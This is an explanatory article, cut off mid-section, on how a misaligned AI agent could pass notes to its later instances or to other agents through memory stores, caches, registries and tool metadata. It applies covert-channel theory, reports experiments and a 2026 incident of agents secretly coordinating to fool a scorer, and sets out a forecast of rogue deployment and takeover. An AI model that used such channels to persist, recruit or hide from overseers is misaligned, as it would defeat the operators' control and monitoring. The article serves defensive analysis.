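# How a misaligned AI model could use shared tools, memory and caches to persist or coordinate

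## AI agents, the tools they share and the records they leave

An AI agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools, so that it can act as well as answer. Agents install software, edit files, call online services and save notes, and other agents later read much of what they leave behind. These records mostly help agents work faster and continue earlier work. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might also be able to use them to pass information to later copies of itself or to other models. Whether it can depends on which places the agents share, who can write to them, who reads them, and how much of this the operators can see.

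### Agents, instances, runs and sandboxes

*A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a holiday, for which a chatbot can write a travel plan, while an agent can check the weather, buy the tickets and book the hotel. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude.) In each turn of the loop, the model writes a request, such as a request to open a file. An ordinary program, which engineers call the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model reads the result and writes its next request, and the loop continues until the model reports that the task is complete or something stops it.

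The model's commands usually run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. A typical sandbox is a temporary virtual computer with its own files and a restricted connection to outside systems.

An instance is one running copy of a model. A company can run thousands of instances of the same model at once, each with its own context, which is the set of instructions, messages and tool results currently in its input. No instance has built-in access to another's context. A run is one agent's work on one task, from start to shutdown.

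What an instance reads during a run doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produced. What it learns about its task is instead stored in its context and the sandbox's files, and the operator normally discards both when the run ends. The next run starts from the same weights with a fresh context. In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani repeats Anthropic's comparison to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift.

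The operator may keep much more than the instance does. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service in which a log of everything that happened is stored outside both the harness and the sandbox. If the harness crashes, a replacement reads the log and resumes from the last event. But the log is for continuing the same task, and an instance that starts a new task cannot see it.

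Agents run into the same problem during long tasks. Osmani notes that even a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens, or word fragments, fills up. Models also recall details less accurately as the window fills. Anthropic describes one remedy, compaction, in which the model summarises its context and continues from the summary. Another is to let the agent write notes to a file and read them back later. A Claude agent playing the video game Pokémon kept maps and tallies this way over thousands of steps, and after each context reset it read its notes and continued playing.

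### Four kinds of shared store

A shared store is any place that one run of an agent can write to and another can read from, and a place that holds a note can become one when the note outlasts the run that wrote it. Agent systems commonly include such stores. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Hu, 2026) examined 70 publicly available agent projects and found that they favoured files and layered combinations of storage for keeping context, and that most organised their tools through registries. Moderate isolation was common, but high-standard auditing was rare.

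#### Registries

A registry is a catalogue from which agents or developers fetch packages, tools or skills (a skill is a bundle of instructions and files for one kind of job). PyPI, for example, is the public catalogue of Python packages, and an agent that needs to draw a chart can fetch a charting package from it. Without registries, every agent would have to write such code itself, and nobody could send a correction to all users at once. The people who publish to a registry and the people who install from it are often strangers, and the user of a package may be an agent acting alone. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) gives the example of a coding agent that decides to download a software library without human oversight.

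#### Tool metadata

Tool metadata is the name, description and parameter notes that tell a model what a tool does. Most of it now uses a common format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic proposed in November 2024. Kong and colleagues report that hundreds of companies adopted it within months, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Without a common format, developers would have to build a separate connection for every pairing of model and service. The agent's software requests a list of tools from a server and places each tool's metadata in the model's context, and the model uses this metadata to choose a tool. Model Context Protocol (2026) gives the example of a tool named get_weather, with a one-line description of the weather information it returns. Without this metadata, the model would not know that the tool existed or what input to give it.

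Whoever runs a tool's server can change the tool's description, but an agent that only calls the tool normally cannot. The Model Context Protocol specification lets the list of tools change over time, though not as a side effect of other requests on the same connection. It also requires the agent's software to treat a tool's annotations, which are optional notes on how the tool behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Tools can also store data. In the specification's shopping basket example, the server keeps the contents under an identifier that outlasts any single connection, so two runs with access to the same basket could use it as a shared store.

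#### Memory stores

A memory store is saved text or data that an agent can read in later sessions. A typical entry records a customer's preferred date format. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a store that appears as a folder inside the sandbox and holds up to 2,000 documents of up to 100 kilobytes each. Several sessions can share one store, and their changes stay synchronized. Agents can write to the store by default, but the developer can restrict them to reading.

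Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives customer figures that show what would be lost without memory. The retailer Rakuten reported 97% fewer first-pass errors from agents that carried lessons from one session to the next, and the document company Wisedocs verified documents 30% faster. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a further feature called "dreaming", which goes through past sessions and memory stores on a schedule and reorganises the memories so that one agent's lesson can reach the others. Developers can review these changes first or let them take effect automatically.

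Agents can trust a stored note more than they should. *Agent memory*, from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), an industry body, distinguishes a convention that a project's maintainers approved from something an agent inferred while working, and warns that the inference can be mistaken for an approved convention when both are in the same file. This can do harm even if the agent that wrote the note is not misaligned. Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that the agent treats as instructions. Anthropic cautions that a successful injection could put malicious content into a writable store, where later sessions would read it as trusted memory.

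#### Caches

A cache stores copies of earlier results to avoid fetching or computing them again. A web browser, for example, saves the logo of a site the user visits daily. In a company that runs many agents, an internal package repository may keep a copy of each package that any agent requests from the internet and supply it to other agents that request it later. Model providers also keep prompt caches, which store the results of computation on text that a model has already processed. Without caches, agents would get the same results more slowly and at greater cost, and an outage at an outside supplier could halt all of them.

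For defenders, an important difference between caches and memory stores is that an agent fills a cache just by fetching something during normal work, whereas saving a memory is a deliberate act and is logged as one. The people who set up the cache may never have thought of it as a place where agents write.

### Persistence and coordination

A misaligned model could use messages in a shared store to persist or to coordinate. Persistence means reaching its own later instances, which are runs of the same model that start after the current one ends. Coordination means reaching other models or instances that are already running. A message meant to persist has to outlast the sandbox, and perhaps several rounds of cleanup, while a message between two agents running at the same time only has to last until the other agent reads it. One store can serve both purposes, as a memory store does when today's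 parallel sessions and next week's sessions all read it.

Persistence in this sense also requires less than a rogue deployment, in which copies of a model run inside an organisation without its authorisation or oversight. Information can persist even when every run is authorised.

Most communication between agents is authorised. In Anthropic's arrangement, a lead agent divides a job among specialist agents, which work in parallel on shared files. The developer can trace which agent did what and in which order. Google's Agent-to-Agent Protocol, which Kong and colleagues date to April 2025, is a standard that lets agents communicate and collaborate. Developers build these systems because dividing the work is effective. For example, a sub-agent can read tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand.

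Agents may communicate without authorisation through a path that the system's designers did not intend for communication, which security engineers call a covert channel. They may also use an intended path, such as a memory store, for a purpose nobody approved. A message board, meaning a shared store that agents have turned into a place for exchanging messages, can arise either way. Closing unintended paths does not prevent misuse of a memory store, which has to stay open for the agents' proper work.

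### Scheming and reward hacking

Showing that an agent could leave a message does not explain why it did. The agent may have been scheming, which means pursuing unintended aims while deliberately hiding this from overseers. Some papers use the term more broadly than others. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) describes the worry as AI systems that "covertly pursue misaligned goals", whereas *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) counts any pursuit of misaligned goals as scheming, whether or not it is concealed. The narrower meaning is more useful to a defender because open and hidden misbehaviour call for different safeguards.

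Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. For example, a coding agent whose score depends on passing a set of tests may edit the tests. An agent can do this without a long-term plan or any opposition to human oversight. *Lessons from a Chimp* attributes such behaviour to training in which the developers specified the reward incompletely, and points to a large literature on it.

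Reward hacking and scheming are easy to confuse when a reward-hacking agent covers its tracks. If the agent expects an automated scorer to disqualify cheats, hiding the cheat is part of getting the score. Concealment by itself therefore does not establish scheming, and one also has to know whom the agent was hiding from and why. Unauthorised coordination does not establish scheming by itself either. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another made contact through a shared package repository. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' large joint projects aimed at fooling an automated scorer.

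*Lessons from a Chimp* adds that scheming is particularly concerning when a system has both the propensity and the capability for it. Experiments often measure only one of the two. If researchers instruct an agent to leave a message for another instance and it succeeds, they learn something about its capability but very little about what it would do unasked.

### Five steps from one run to another

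Suppose a company has an agent compile a sales summary every Monday. One Monday, a file called regions.csv is missing from the data folder, where the agent's instructions place it. The agent finds the file in the archive folder, finishes the summary and saves a memory: "regions.csv has moved from data to archive." A week later, a new instance starts the task without the earlier run's context. Five steps have to succeed for the note to affect this new run.

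1. An agent can write it. The company gave the first agent write access to the memory store. Under the read-only setting that Anthropic documents, the file system would have rejected the note.

2. The record survives. Had the agent saved its note among the sandbox's temporary files, the note would have gone when the sandbox did. The memory store remains. Even so, an employee may delete the note, or an automatic tidying process may merge it with others and drop the file's name.

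3. Another instance finds it. The new run needs access to the same store, which in Anthropic's service the developer must attach at the start of the session. The service then adds the folder's location and a short description to the agent's instructions. The agent still has to open the right document, possibly out of hundreds.

4. That instance understands it. The note names the file and both folders. "It's in the other place now" would have been clear enough to its writer and useless to an instance that never saw the first place.

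5. That instance acts on it. The second agent goes straight to the archive folder. It could also read the note and ignore it, for example because this week's instructions give a different path.

If a second agent had needed regions.csv on that first Monday, the same steps would have been a case of coordination.

The fifth step is the hardest to demonstrate. The second agent might have looked in the archive folder anyway, as the first one did, so an investigator who sees it open the right file cannot yet conclude that the note led it there. To test that, the investigator has to run the same model on the same task without the note and compare the results. The earlier steps are easier to trace, at least where the operator keeps provenance, a record of who wrote an item, when, and from what sources. Anthropic's memory stores save an unalterable version of every change and attribute an agent's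 writes to its session. The session's log records both what the agent read and what it wrote. A cache or a package registry may record much less.

A message from a misaligned model would have to complete the same five steps, and failing at any one would stop it. An agent that addresses a note to its future instances has completed the first step. Separate evidence is needed to show whether the note was still there a week later and whether any instance opened it.

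## What security theory says about closing unintended channels

Decades before AI agents existed, computer scientists were studying how to stop one program from passing information to another. Their methods let a defender work out which shared stores could carry a message between two runs, and how long that message could be.

### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives confidential data to a program that someone else wrote, which Lampson calls a service. A tax program, for instance, needs the customer's income. Access controls can keep the service out of the customer's other files, but they cannot stop it from passing on the data the customer gave it. Lampson calls the task of preventing this the confinement problem. He points out that a leak generally leaves no sign, whereas a service that does its job badly at least produces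 wrong answers that the customer can notice.

Lampson's list of possible leaks begins with memory. A service that keeps memory between calls can collect a caller's data and return it to the service's owner when the owner next calls. A confined program must therefore be memoryless, which Lampson thought was easy to enforce on most systems of the day. An agent with a writable memory store is designed to keep information between calls, so it doesn't meet this condition.

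Other leaks pass through something outside the program, and Lampson sorted these paths into three categories:

- Storage channels are places that the service can write to and an unconfined program can read, either straight away or later. A file in the owner's directory is one.
- Legitimate channels are outputs that the service has to produce anyway, such as its bill.
- Covert channels are not meant for transferring information at all. His example was the service's effect on the load of the computer.

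Memory stores and package caches count as storage in Lampson's scheme, and the answer that an agent returns to its user is a legitimate channel. Engineers now use "covert channel" more broadly than Lampson did, to include storage that programs misuse.

Forbidding a memoryless program to call any other program would be enough to confine it. Lampson rejected this total isolation as "quite impractical" because even a request to the operating system is a call. He instead allowed calls, provided that every program called is either trusted or itself confined. A confined program must be memoryless, but a package cache has to store data between requests, so the operator has to trust it.

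Lampson thought such trust was hard to earn because the programmer has to list and block every channel, and he doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in even a moderately complex system. He proposed that the customer specify in advance everything the service feeds into legitimate and covert channels, and that the operating system enforce this, slowing the program down if necessary. He expected enforcement to take a lot of resources. A customer who could accept some leakage might settle for a limit on how much information the channels can carry.

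According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded two years later that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels in Lampson's narrow sense seemed to reduce performance unreasonably. This helps defenders somewhat, because the stores that agents share are mostly storage channels, but agents need many of them to stay open.

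### Noninterference

Lampson described how to block leaks. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defined success as noninterference, meaning that nothing one group of users does affects what another group can see.

Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, which the US National Computer Security Center published, puts the definition in simple symbols. Let X and Y be two users, or two runs. Let w be any sequence of inputs to the system that ends with an input from Y, and let Y(w) be the output that Y receives for that last input. Let w/X be the same sequence with all of X's inputs deleted. Then X does not interfere with Y if, for every possible w,

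Y(w) = Y(w/X)

Suppose X saves a note and Y then asks for a list of notes. To test this sequence, the analyst removes X's input and checks whether Y still gets the same list. Y's output has to stay the same for every sequence of inputs, so a single difference shows interference, even if it appears only after a long delay.

Goguen and Meseguer give the example of a file that doesn't exist at the start. If creating, changing or deleting it must not interfere with a certain user, the system must always report to that user that the file does not exist, whatever anyone else has done.

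A useful shared service rarely meets this standard. In the Monday sales summary example, the second run's request for notes would return nothing if the first run had not saved one. The first run therefore interferes with the second, as the company intended when it attached the memory store. A package cache is a less obvious case. The second run gets the same package either way, but usually gets it sooner if another run has already fetched it. If the analyst counts response time as part of the output, the cache also fails the test, because its purpose is to make later requests faster.

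Even a confirmation of delivery can leak information. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) described a database in which a program handling ordinary data sends a message to one handling secret data. The sender needs to know that the message arrived, but the timing of the reply depends on the secret side, so it can carry information back. One proposed design blocks the reply and immediately returns an empty response. The sender then can't tell whether its message arrived, and may reset data that the other program still needs. Moskowitz and Kang argued from such conflicts that engineers can never totally eliminate covert channels from many practical high-assurance systems.

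A weaker rule is often closer to what operators want. In *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, Rushby (1992) studied policies under which information may pass from one part of a system to another only through a named intermediary. In one of his examples, top-secret material can reach people with lower clearance only through a "downgrader". An agent operator could similarly require that one run's notes reach another run only through a reviewer. The operator can then use Rushby's mathematics to prove that no route in the modelled system bypasses the reviewer, but must still decide what the reviewer should let through.

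Most of this early work was about leaks of confidential information. A misaligned model's note is often dangerous because another run will act on it, which is a failure of integrity. Gligor noted that the same analysis applies to integrity, and gave the example of an accounts program that takes illegal input from a less trusted user and prints cheques for questionable reasons. *SPA (2026)* applies both ideas to agents by labelling information for confidentiality and integrity separately.

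### The shared resource matrix

To find channels systematically, a defender can use a method that Kemmerer, in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology*, published in 1983. It goes as follows.

1. The analyst lists every resource that more than one process can read or change, and splits each into attributes. A file, for example, has contents, a size and a locked or unlocked state, and two processes may be able to see different ones. The attributes become the rows of a table.
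2. The analyst lists every operation that the system offers, such as opening or writing a file. These become the columns.
3. In each cell, the analyst writes R if the operation reads the attribute, M if it modifies the attribute, or both.
4. The analyst adds indirect reads. If one operation reads a password file and updates a list of active users, anyone who reads that list may learn something about the passwords. Kemmerer called this step the transitive closure, and the analyst repeats it until no new entries appear.
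5. Only rows with both an R and an M can hold a storage channel, so the analyst discards the others. Each remaining case gets one of four verdicts: the two processes already have a legal channel, the reader learns nothing useful, the sender and receiver are the same process, or a potential channel exists.
6. For each potential channel, the analyst looks for a realistic way to use it, including some means for the two sides to start and keep in step. The analyst then estimates its speed and decides whether to block it, slow it down or ignore it.

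Kemmerer demonstrated the method on a toy file system with eight operations. Five attributes had both an R and an M, and two of those were potential channels. He also reported its use on a real network device, where the worst channel could carry 5,000 bits per second and a typical one could carry 20. The designers then changed the device to block or slow these channels.

A small matrix for agents might look like this. Suppose a company uses one agent, run A, to compile sales figures and another, run B, to check invoices. Run A may leave shared notes for run B, but run B may not send anything to run A. Both runs can fetch packages through a common cache and list its contents. Neither can publish a package or edit a tool's description. An automatic tidying process reads all the notes in the memory store and updates an index that both runs can see. To keep the table short, it has one column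 for each run and one for the tidying process, instead of one for each operation. An R in brackets marks an indirect read.

| Shared resource | Attribute | Run A | Run B | Tidying process | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package cache | Contents of a package | R | R | – | Discard: neither run can change it |
| Package cache | List of packages held | R, M | R, M | – | Potential channel from B to A |
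| Memory store | Shared notes | R, M | R | R | Legal channel from A to B |
| Memory store | Run B's private notes | (R) | R, M | R | Potential channel from B to A |
| Memory store | Index of notes | R | R | R, M | Makes the private notes indirectly readable |
| Tool catalogue | Tool descriptions | R | R | – | Discard: neither run can change them |
| Tool catalogue | Run A's saved favourites | R, M | – | – | Same run reads and writes |

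The fourth step matters because of cases like the private notes. Run A has no permission to open them, but the tidying process reads them and updates an index that run A reads. Someone who checked only permissions would miss this channel. The company could exclude private notes from the index, but would lose whatever useful lessons they contain. It could also give each run its own package cache, but would then have to download many packages twice.

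Run A can also change the cache's list of packages, and run B can see the change. Under Kemmerer's rules, this channel from run A to run B doesn't matter, because run A is already allowed to write to run B through the shared notes. Those rules are too lenient for agents. The company may log and review every shared note but keep only a sparse record of package requests, and run A could then use the cache to send run B information that no one reviews.

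The discarded rows are safe only while the permissions stay the same. If a later update let agents publish packages, the first row would gain an M and become by far the largest channel in the table. Kemmerer recommended updating the matrix as a system changes.

A matrix is also only as accurate as the description it is built from. Gligor compared a matrix that analysts had built from the reference manuals of Secure Xenix, an operating system, with an automated analysis of its source code. Working from the manuals, the analysts had missed about half of the relevant operations for one attribute and a third for another. Customers of a hosted memory service are in a similar position because they can see its documentation but not its code. Tools that trace information through a formal specification can instead flag too much. In one project, only 14 of the 68 flows they flagged caused covert channels.

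### How much a channel can carry

If an agent can fill a field with n characters, each chosen from k symbols, it can write kⁿ different strings. The field can therefore carry at most log₂(kⁿ) = n log₂ k bits. With 64 symbols, a 200-character description can carry up to 200 × 6 = 1,200 bits. A message hidden in ordinary-looking text would have to be shorter.

The best-known official limits on covert channels are in *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a section of the US Defense Department's criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book, which was first published in 1983 and became a department standard in 1985. The guideline classes a channel faster than 100 bits per second as "high", because many computer terminals ran at about that rate and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak information as fast as an ordinary device. A channel below 1 bit per second is acceptable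 in most settings, since removing it could cost a great deal. Wherever possible, administrators should be able to audit any channel that might exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

Sending three different amounts of information at those three rates would take the following times. The largest amount is 100 kilobytes, the maximum size of a document in Anthropic's memory stores. The smallest is an 11-bit pointer, which can identify any one of the 2,000 documents such a store can hold because 2¹¹ is 2,048.

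| Message | Size in bits | At 100 bits per second | At 1 bit per second | At 0.1 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full memory document | 800,000 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 9 days | 93 days |
| 200-character field | 1,200 | 12 seconds | 20 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Pointer to one document | 11 | 0.1 seconds | 11 seconds | 1 minute 50 seconds |

A slow channel is an obstacle to anyone trying to send the whole document. The speed hardly matters when the receiving run already has permission to open the memory store and needs to learn only which document to read, because the slow channel then carries only the pointer and the text travels through the store. Gligor cites an analysis in which decoy processes cut the speed of typical channels by up to about 75%. With a 75% cut, sending the pointer would take 44 seconds instead of 11.

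A channel's average rate is also a poor guide to its risk when agents write rarely. If a system lets an agent rewrite a 200-character field only once a day, the agent can still pass on a short paragraph of instructions each day. That channel averages 0.014 bits per second, about a seventh of the rate above which the Orange Book calls for auditing.

Moskowitz and Kang made the general point with an artificial channel that slows down as it is used. The first bit takes 1 clock tick to send, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate, n/(2ⁿ − 1), falls towards zero as the message grows. The channel's capacity is therefore zero by the standard definition, but it still delivers a 4-bit message perfectly in 15 ticks. They proposed using a "small message criterion" alongside capacity to specify how long a message a system may leak,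 in how much time and how accurately. A later survey, *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement*, likewise separates systems that a small fixed leak would compromise from those that only a sustained flow would compromise.

How much leakage is tolerable therefore depends on how valuable the leaked data is. Gligor compared a store of 10,000 satellite images with a 64-bit encryption key. A channel of 10,000 bits per second would take more than three minutes to leak each image and would leak less than 0.2% of the collection in an hour, which he considered negligible. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak the key in under 11 minutes. He conceded that no specific policy justified the Orange Book's lower limits and advised operators to set their own after studying the threat. For agents that share a large store, a pointer is more like the key than the images, because it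 is short but can direct another agent to much more data.

Auditing can help where slowing a channel does not, but Gligor warned that auditors often cannot tell whether an operation is being used as a channel or innocently. A package request looks much the same in a log whether or not the agent wanted the package.

### A hostile program and a complete list

All these methods assume the worst about the program. Lampson wanted to confine any program, however it behaved. Kemmerer assumed that sender and receiver were colluding, and in his examples they have agreed on where to look and what each signal means. Two runs of an agent may have no such agreement, so a channel's capacity can greatly overstate how much information would get through in practice.

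The methods can also miss channels, because they start from a list of shared resources that somebody has to compile. Kemmerer stated that his matrix increases confidence but does not guarantee finding every channel. Goguen and Meseguer's test excludes information that users obtain outside the system, so two sandboxes could pass it on paper even if both had access to the same public website. Agents make the list harder to maintain, because they install software and connect to new services as they work, and each addition may introduce another shared store.

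The theory also can't be used to predict whether a model would use a channel. An M in the matrix means that a run can change something, and it would be there even if the model were perfectly aligned. A company could find a dozen potential channels between agents that never use any of them. Blocking a channel works whatever the model's aims, but it costs money and slows the system down. How much expense and delay an operator should accept depends partly on how likely the model is to exploit the channel, and estimating that requires evidence about models.

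## Why a scheming model might write to other instances

A channel between runs is dangerous only if a model has a reason to use it. The simplest reason is that a run often ends within hours, while a note in a memory store can remain for months.

### A record can outlast its run

The argument that a misaligned model would try to persist has four premises.

1. The model wants something beyond its current task, and whether it gets this depends on what happens after the run. It may, for example, want to stop the company from replacing it.
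2. The instance cannot bring this about before its run ends. It may lack the time, or a permission that only other sessions have.
3. A record can outlast the run, and a later instance may read it and act on it.
4. The model expects to gain more from leaving the record than it risks by doing so.

If all four hold, the model has a reason to leave a record, almost whatever its goal. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means, such as money, computing power or, here, help from later instances.

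The third premise is true of any system with a writable memory store. The fourth is less certain, because a note can expose its writer. Let q be the chance that a later instance acts on the note and B the model's benefit if it does. Let d be the chance that an overseer discovers the note and L the model's loss if that happens. Writing the note is worthwhile only if qB > dL. If discovery is twice as likely as success, the benefit has to be more than twice the loss. A cautious scheming model might therefore write nothing, so a defender who finds no suspicious notes cannot conclude that the model is aligned.

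Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, tested whether models with such an aim leave notes. They used written instructions to give a model a misaligned aim in a session where it could not act on it, then ran a second session with neutral instructions where it could. When the first instructions stated the aim outright, the first instance saved it and the second carried it out in 58% of runs. Some of those instructions also suggested carrying the aim into later sessions, so this figure is weak evidence that models would do so on their own initiative. When the instructions described only what the agent valued, the figure was 18%, and in those runs the model had worked out for itself that a note would help. The behavior never occurred in runs without the misaligned instructions.

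The researchers supplied the aims and used an automated search to find instructions that worked. Their results are therefore evidence that a model with such aims can write notes to other instances, but they don't show how often models have such aims. Das and colleagues likewise claim only that the behaviour can occur.

### The selection argument

*The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, published in May 2025 by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that misaligned values could become common among instances of a model even if very few started with them. The argument starts from the expectation that developers will give models long-term memory because it is useful. Instances of one model work in different contexts, and a few may arrive at unusual values. Most such values, such as a liking for short file names, give an instance no reason to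 spread them. But an instance that wants long-term influence benefits if its successors share its values, so it is more likely to write those values into memory. Any instance that adopts them then has the same reason to pass them on.

Redwood Research gives the example of a model that, in some contexts, dislikes how its developer handles the welfare of AI systems. Usually it does little about this. Occasionally it writes a prominent note to make later instances care more about the issue, and keeps the note secret from the developer because it expects the developer to object to the cost. Over many sessions, the concern could grow into a lasting value strong enough to make the model try to take power over the company.

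If this is right, an audit before release could find nothing wrong, because the misalignment would develop only later. The developer could build a large artificial memory store for the audit, but could not easily reproduce the long history of the model keeping some notes and dropping others across sessions. Redwood Research also counted shared codebases, workplace chat and regular retraining on recent material as memory. It called the risk speculative, since nobody had yet seen a clear example or knew what form long-term memory would take.

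*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, August 2026) extended the argument to groups of agents that cooperate without authorisation. An agent with an ambitious aim needs more resources, so it is more likely to get stuck alone and look for help. The groups that form would therefore tend to have ambitious aims. If members occasionally acquire new aims, those with more ambitious ones would also have more reason to recruit. Deliberate monitoring, or anything else that breaks up such groups, would leave behind the most persistent and best concealed groups. Anderson conceded that OpenAI's agents in 2026 kept to the unambitious aim of passing an evaluation. He also thought it unclear whether ambitious aims spread more easily for any reason other than agents trying harder to spread them.

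### When an idea spreads and when it dies out

A simple model separates how hard agents try from how well they succeed. Suppose some sessions have adopted an idea, and let

- n be the average number of notes about it that each of these sessions writes,
- r be the average number of later sessions that read each note, and
- p be the chance that a session that reads the note adopts the idea.

On average, each adopting session then produces R = n × r × p new ones. If R is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the idea dies out. If R is above 1, the idea spreads until most of the sessions that could adopt it have done so. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) gives a similar rule: if each meeting between agents passes an idea on with probability p, the idea tends to spread exponentially when agents meet more than 1/p others.

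The numbers below are invented to show how the model behaves.

| Case | Notes per session | Reads per note | Chance of adoption | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.1 | 20 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Twice the reads | 0.1 | 40 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Twice the reads, but a reviewer rejects half the notes | 0.05 | 40 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Twice the reads, but a warning makes adoption rare | 0.1 | 40 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

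In the starting case, 100 adopting sessions lead to 60 more, then 36, then about 22, and the total never passes 250. If twice as many sessions read each note, the same 100 lead to 120 more, then 144, reaching about 620 in the tenth round. The company can cause this growth just by letting more sessions read each note, perhaps by running more agents on the same memory store, without any change to the model or the idea.

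Chance also affects whether an idea spreads. In the case with twice the reads, nine in ten adopting sessions write no note. If each of the others writes one note that exactly 40 sessions read, an idea that starts in a single session dies out about 97% of the time. If it starts independently in 100 sessions, the chance that it keeps spreading from at least one of them is about 96%. A small trial could easily miss an idea that would spread in a large deployment.

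A note can also be harmful even when R is low. In the starting case, each note still persuades six of its 20 readers on average, and one of those six may have permissions that the writer lacked.

#### What a developer controls

Developers have the most direct control over reads per note. They decide how many sessions share a store, how long notes last and which notes load automatically. Splitting a store in two, so that each note reaches 20 sessions instead of 40, would lower R from 1.2 to 0.6. Redwood Research suggests separate memory banks, some instances with no memory, and periodic deletion. All of these measures also slow the spread of the useful lessons the company set up the store to share.

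Developers partly control how many notes an agent writes per session. Making the shared store read-only reduces that number to zero. If agents need to write, developers can limit or review the notes, but the model still decides what to put in them.

Adoption is harder to control, because it depends on the model, the text and where the text appears. Papadopoulos and colleagues measured something close to it by using an automated process to evolve messages that asked agents to perform an action and pass the message on. They then had agents meet in pairs, with their contexts wiped between sessions. Agents that had saved the message in a file that loads into their instructions every session passed it on successfully in 55% of meetings. The rate was 17% for agents that had saved it in another file, mostly because they never brought it up. By the 1/p rule, the message would need about two meetings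 per agent to keep spreading in the first case and about six in the second. A developer can therefore slow the spread by not letting agents edit text that loads automatically.

Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to agents' instructions made the agents almost immune to them. Papadopoulos and colleagues called the overall risk "real but currently limited". They had selected the messages for their ability to spread, so an idea that arose by accident would probably spread less well.

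#### What this means for the selection argument

The selection argument gives a reason to expect that instances with influence-seeking values will write many notes (a high n), but not that readers will often adopt those values (a high p). Suppose an instance with a harmful aim writes 0.2 notes per session and readers adopt the aim 10% of the time, while an instance with a harmless habit writes 0.05 notes per session and readers adopt the habit 60% of the time. If each note is read 20 times, R (the product of these three numbers) is 0.4 for the harmful aim and 0.6 for the habit, so the harmful aim spreads less even though instances that have it write four times as many notes.

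Papadopoulos and colleagues found that harmful ideas generally spread less well than benign ones, and that some models rejected them completely. Some ideas also changed as they spread, while others stayed mostly intact over ten steps. One message about AI supremacy gradually merged with the agents' default instructions to be helpful, and later agents passed on a much milder version. Selection favours whatever gets copied, which may not be the first writer's aim. Notes that help with the next task should also attract more readers, so a store might fill with shortcuts for passing tests well before it fills with plans for gaining power.

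### Cotra's argument about a rogue deployment

Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, helped investigate the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents communicated through a package repository and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August 2026 she argued that agents could soon go further and establish a rogue deployment. This is her personal forecast, not a finding of the investigation. She explained it at length in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Ajeya Cotra*.

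Cotra's first premise is that agents seek general-purpose resources. The OpenAI agents worked to improve their internet access partly because it might be useful later. Each had a task and a fixed budget, and as far as the investigators could tell, none had permission to start further agents. Cotra thinks agents with that permission would probably have used it. Unauthorised agents would have no assigned task to finish and possibly no monitoring. The original agents could want this without having a grand aim. In her example, agents with impossible test tasks start a second group whose only job is to find ways for the first group to cheat.

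Cotra's second premise is that the rogue agents could hold out until better models arrived, which she says happens every few weeks. They could send each new model instructions for joining them or, with deeper access to the company's systems, alter its training data. Each model that joined would make the group better at hiding and growing. Meanwhile, the company would hand over more and more of its research to AI. She considers this the most likely route from a rogue deployment to a full AI takeover.

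She said that agents might already be capable of a covert and lasting rogue deployment. If not, she thought it quite likely that they would be within six months, by about February 2027, unless security improved dramatically. This estimate covers only the rogue deployment, which is the first step, and not a takeover. She added that the difficulty depends on each company's security, which she didn't have the expertise or access to judge fully.

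Cotra found it reassuring that the OpenAI agents barely thought about humans, but she suspected that this was just a result of their circumstances. The agents had read that an automated scorer would check their work, so they studied the scorer. They might have studied people if they had expected people to do the checking. She also accepted that slower progress would give humans more chances to notice a rogue deployment, but doubted that having twice as long would guarantee that they noticed.

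Her forecast depends on motives as well as capabilities. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she called focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because in six months agents with the same motives will be much more skilled at searching for holes. If developers manage to train agents that have no motive to cheat, greater skill alone would not lead to a rogue deployment.

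Recruitment looks like the weakest step. A new model would have to trust an invitation from agents it doesn't know, and Papadopoulos and colleagues found that agents became much more suspicious when a message reached them through a social network. The automated process that had worked in private meetings failed to evolve messages that spread through the network by persuasion alone. A model may be less suspicious of a note in its own memory store, which gives defenders a reason to restrict who can write to it. Altering a new model's training data would make persuasion unnecessary, but would require far more access than posting a message.

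### Objections and replies

#### Instances may not share aims

Instances have separate contexts, so one may have an aim that another lacks. Later models also have different weights. Why would a scheming model expect other instances or later models to help it?

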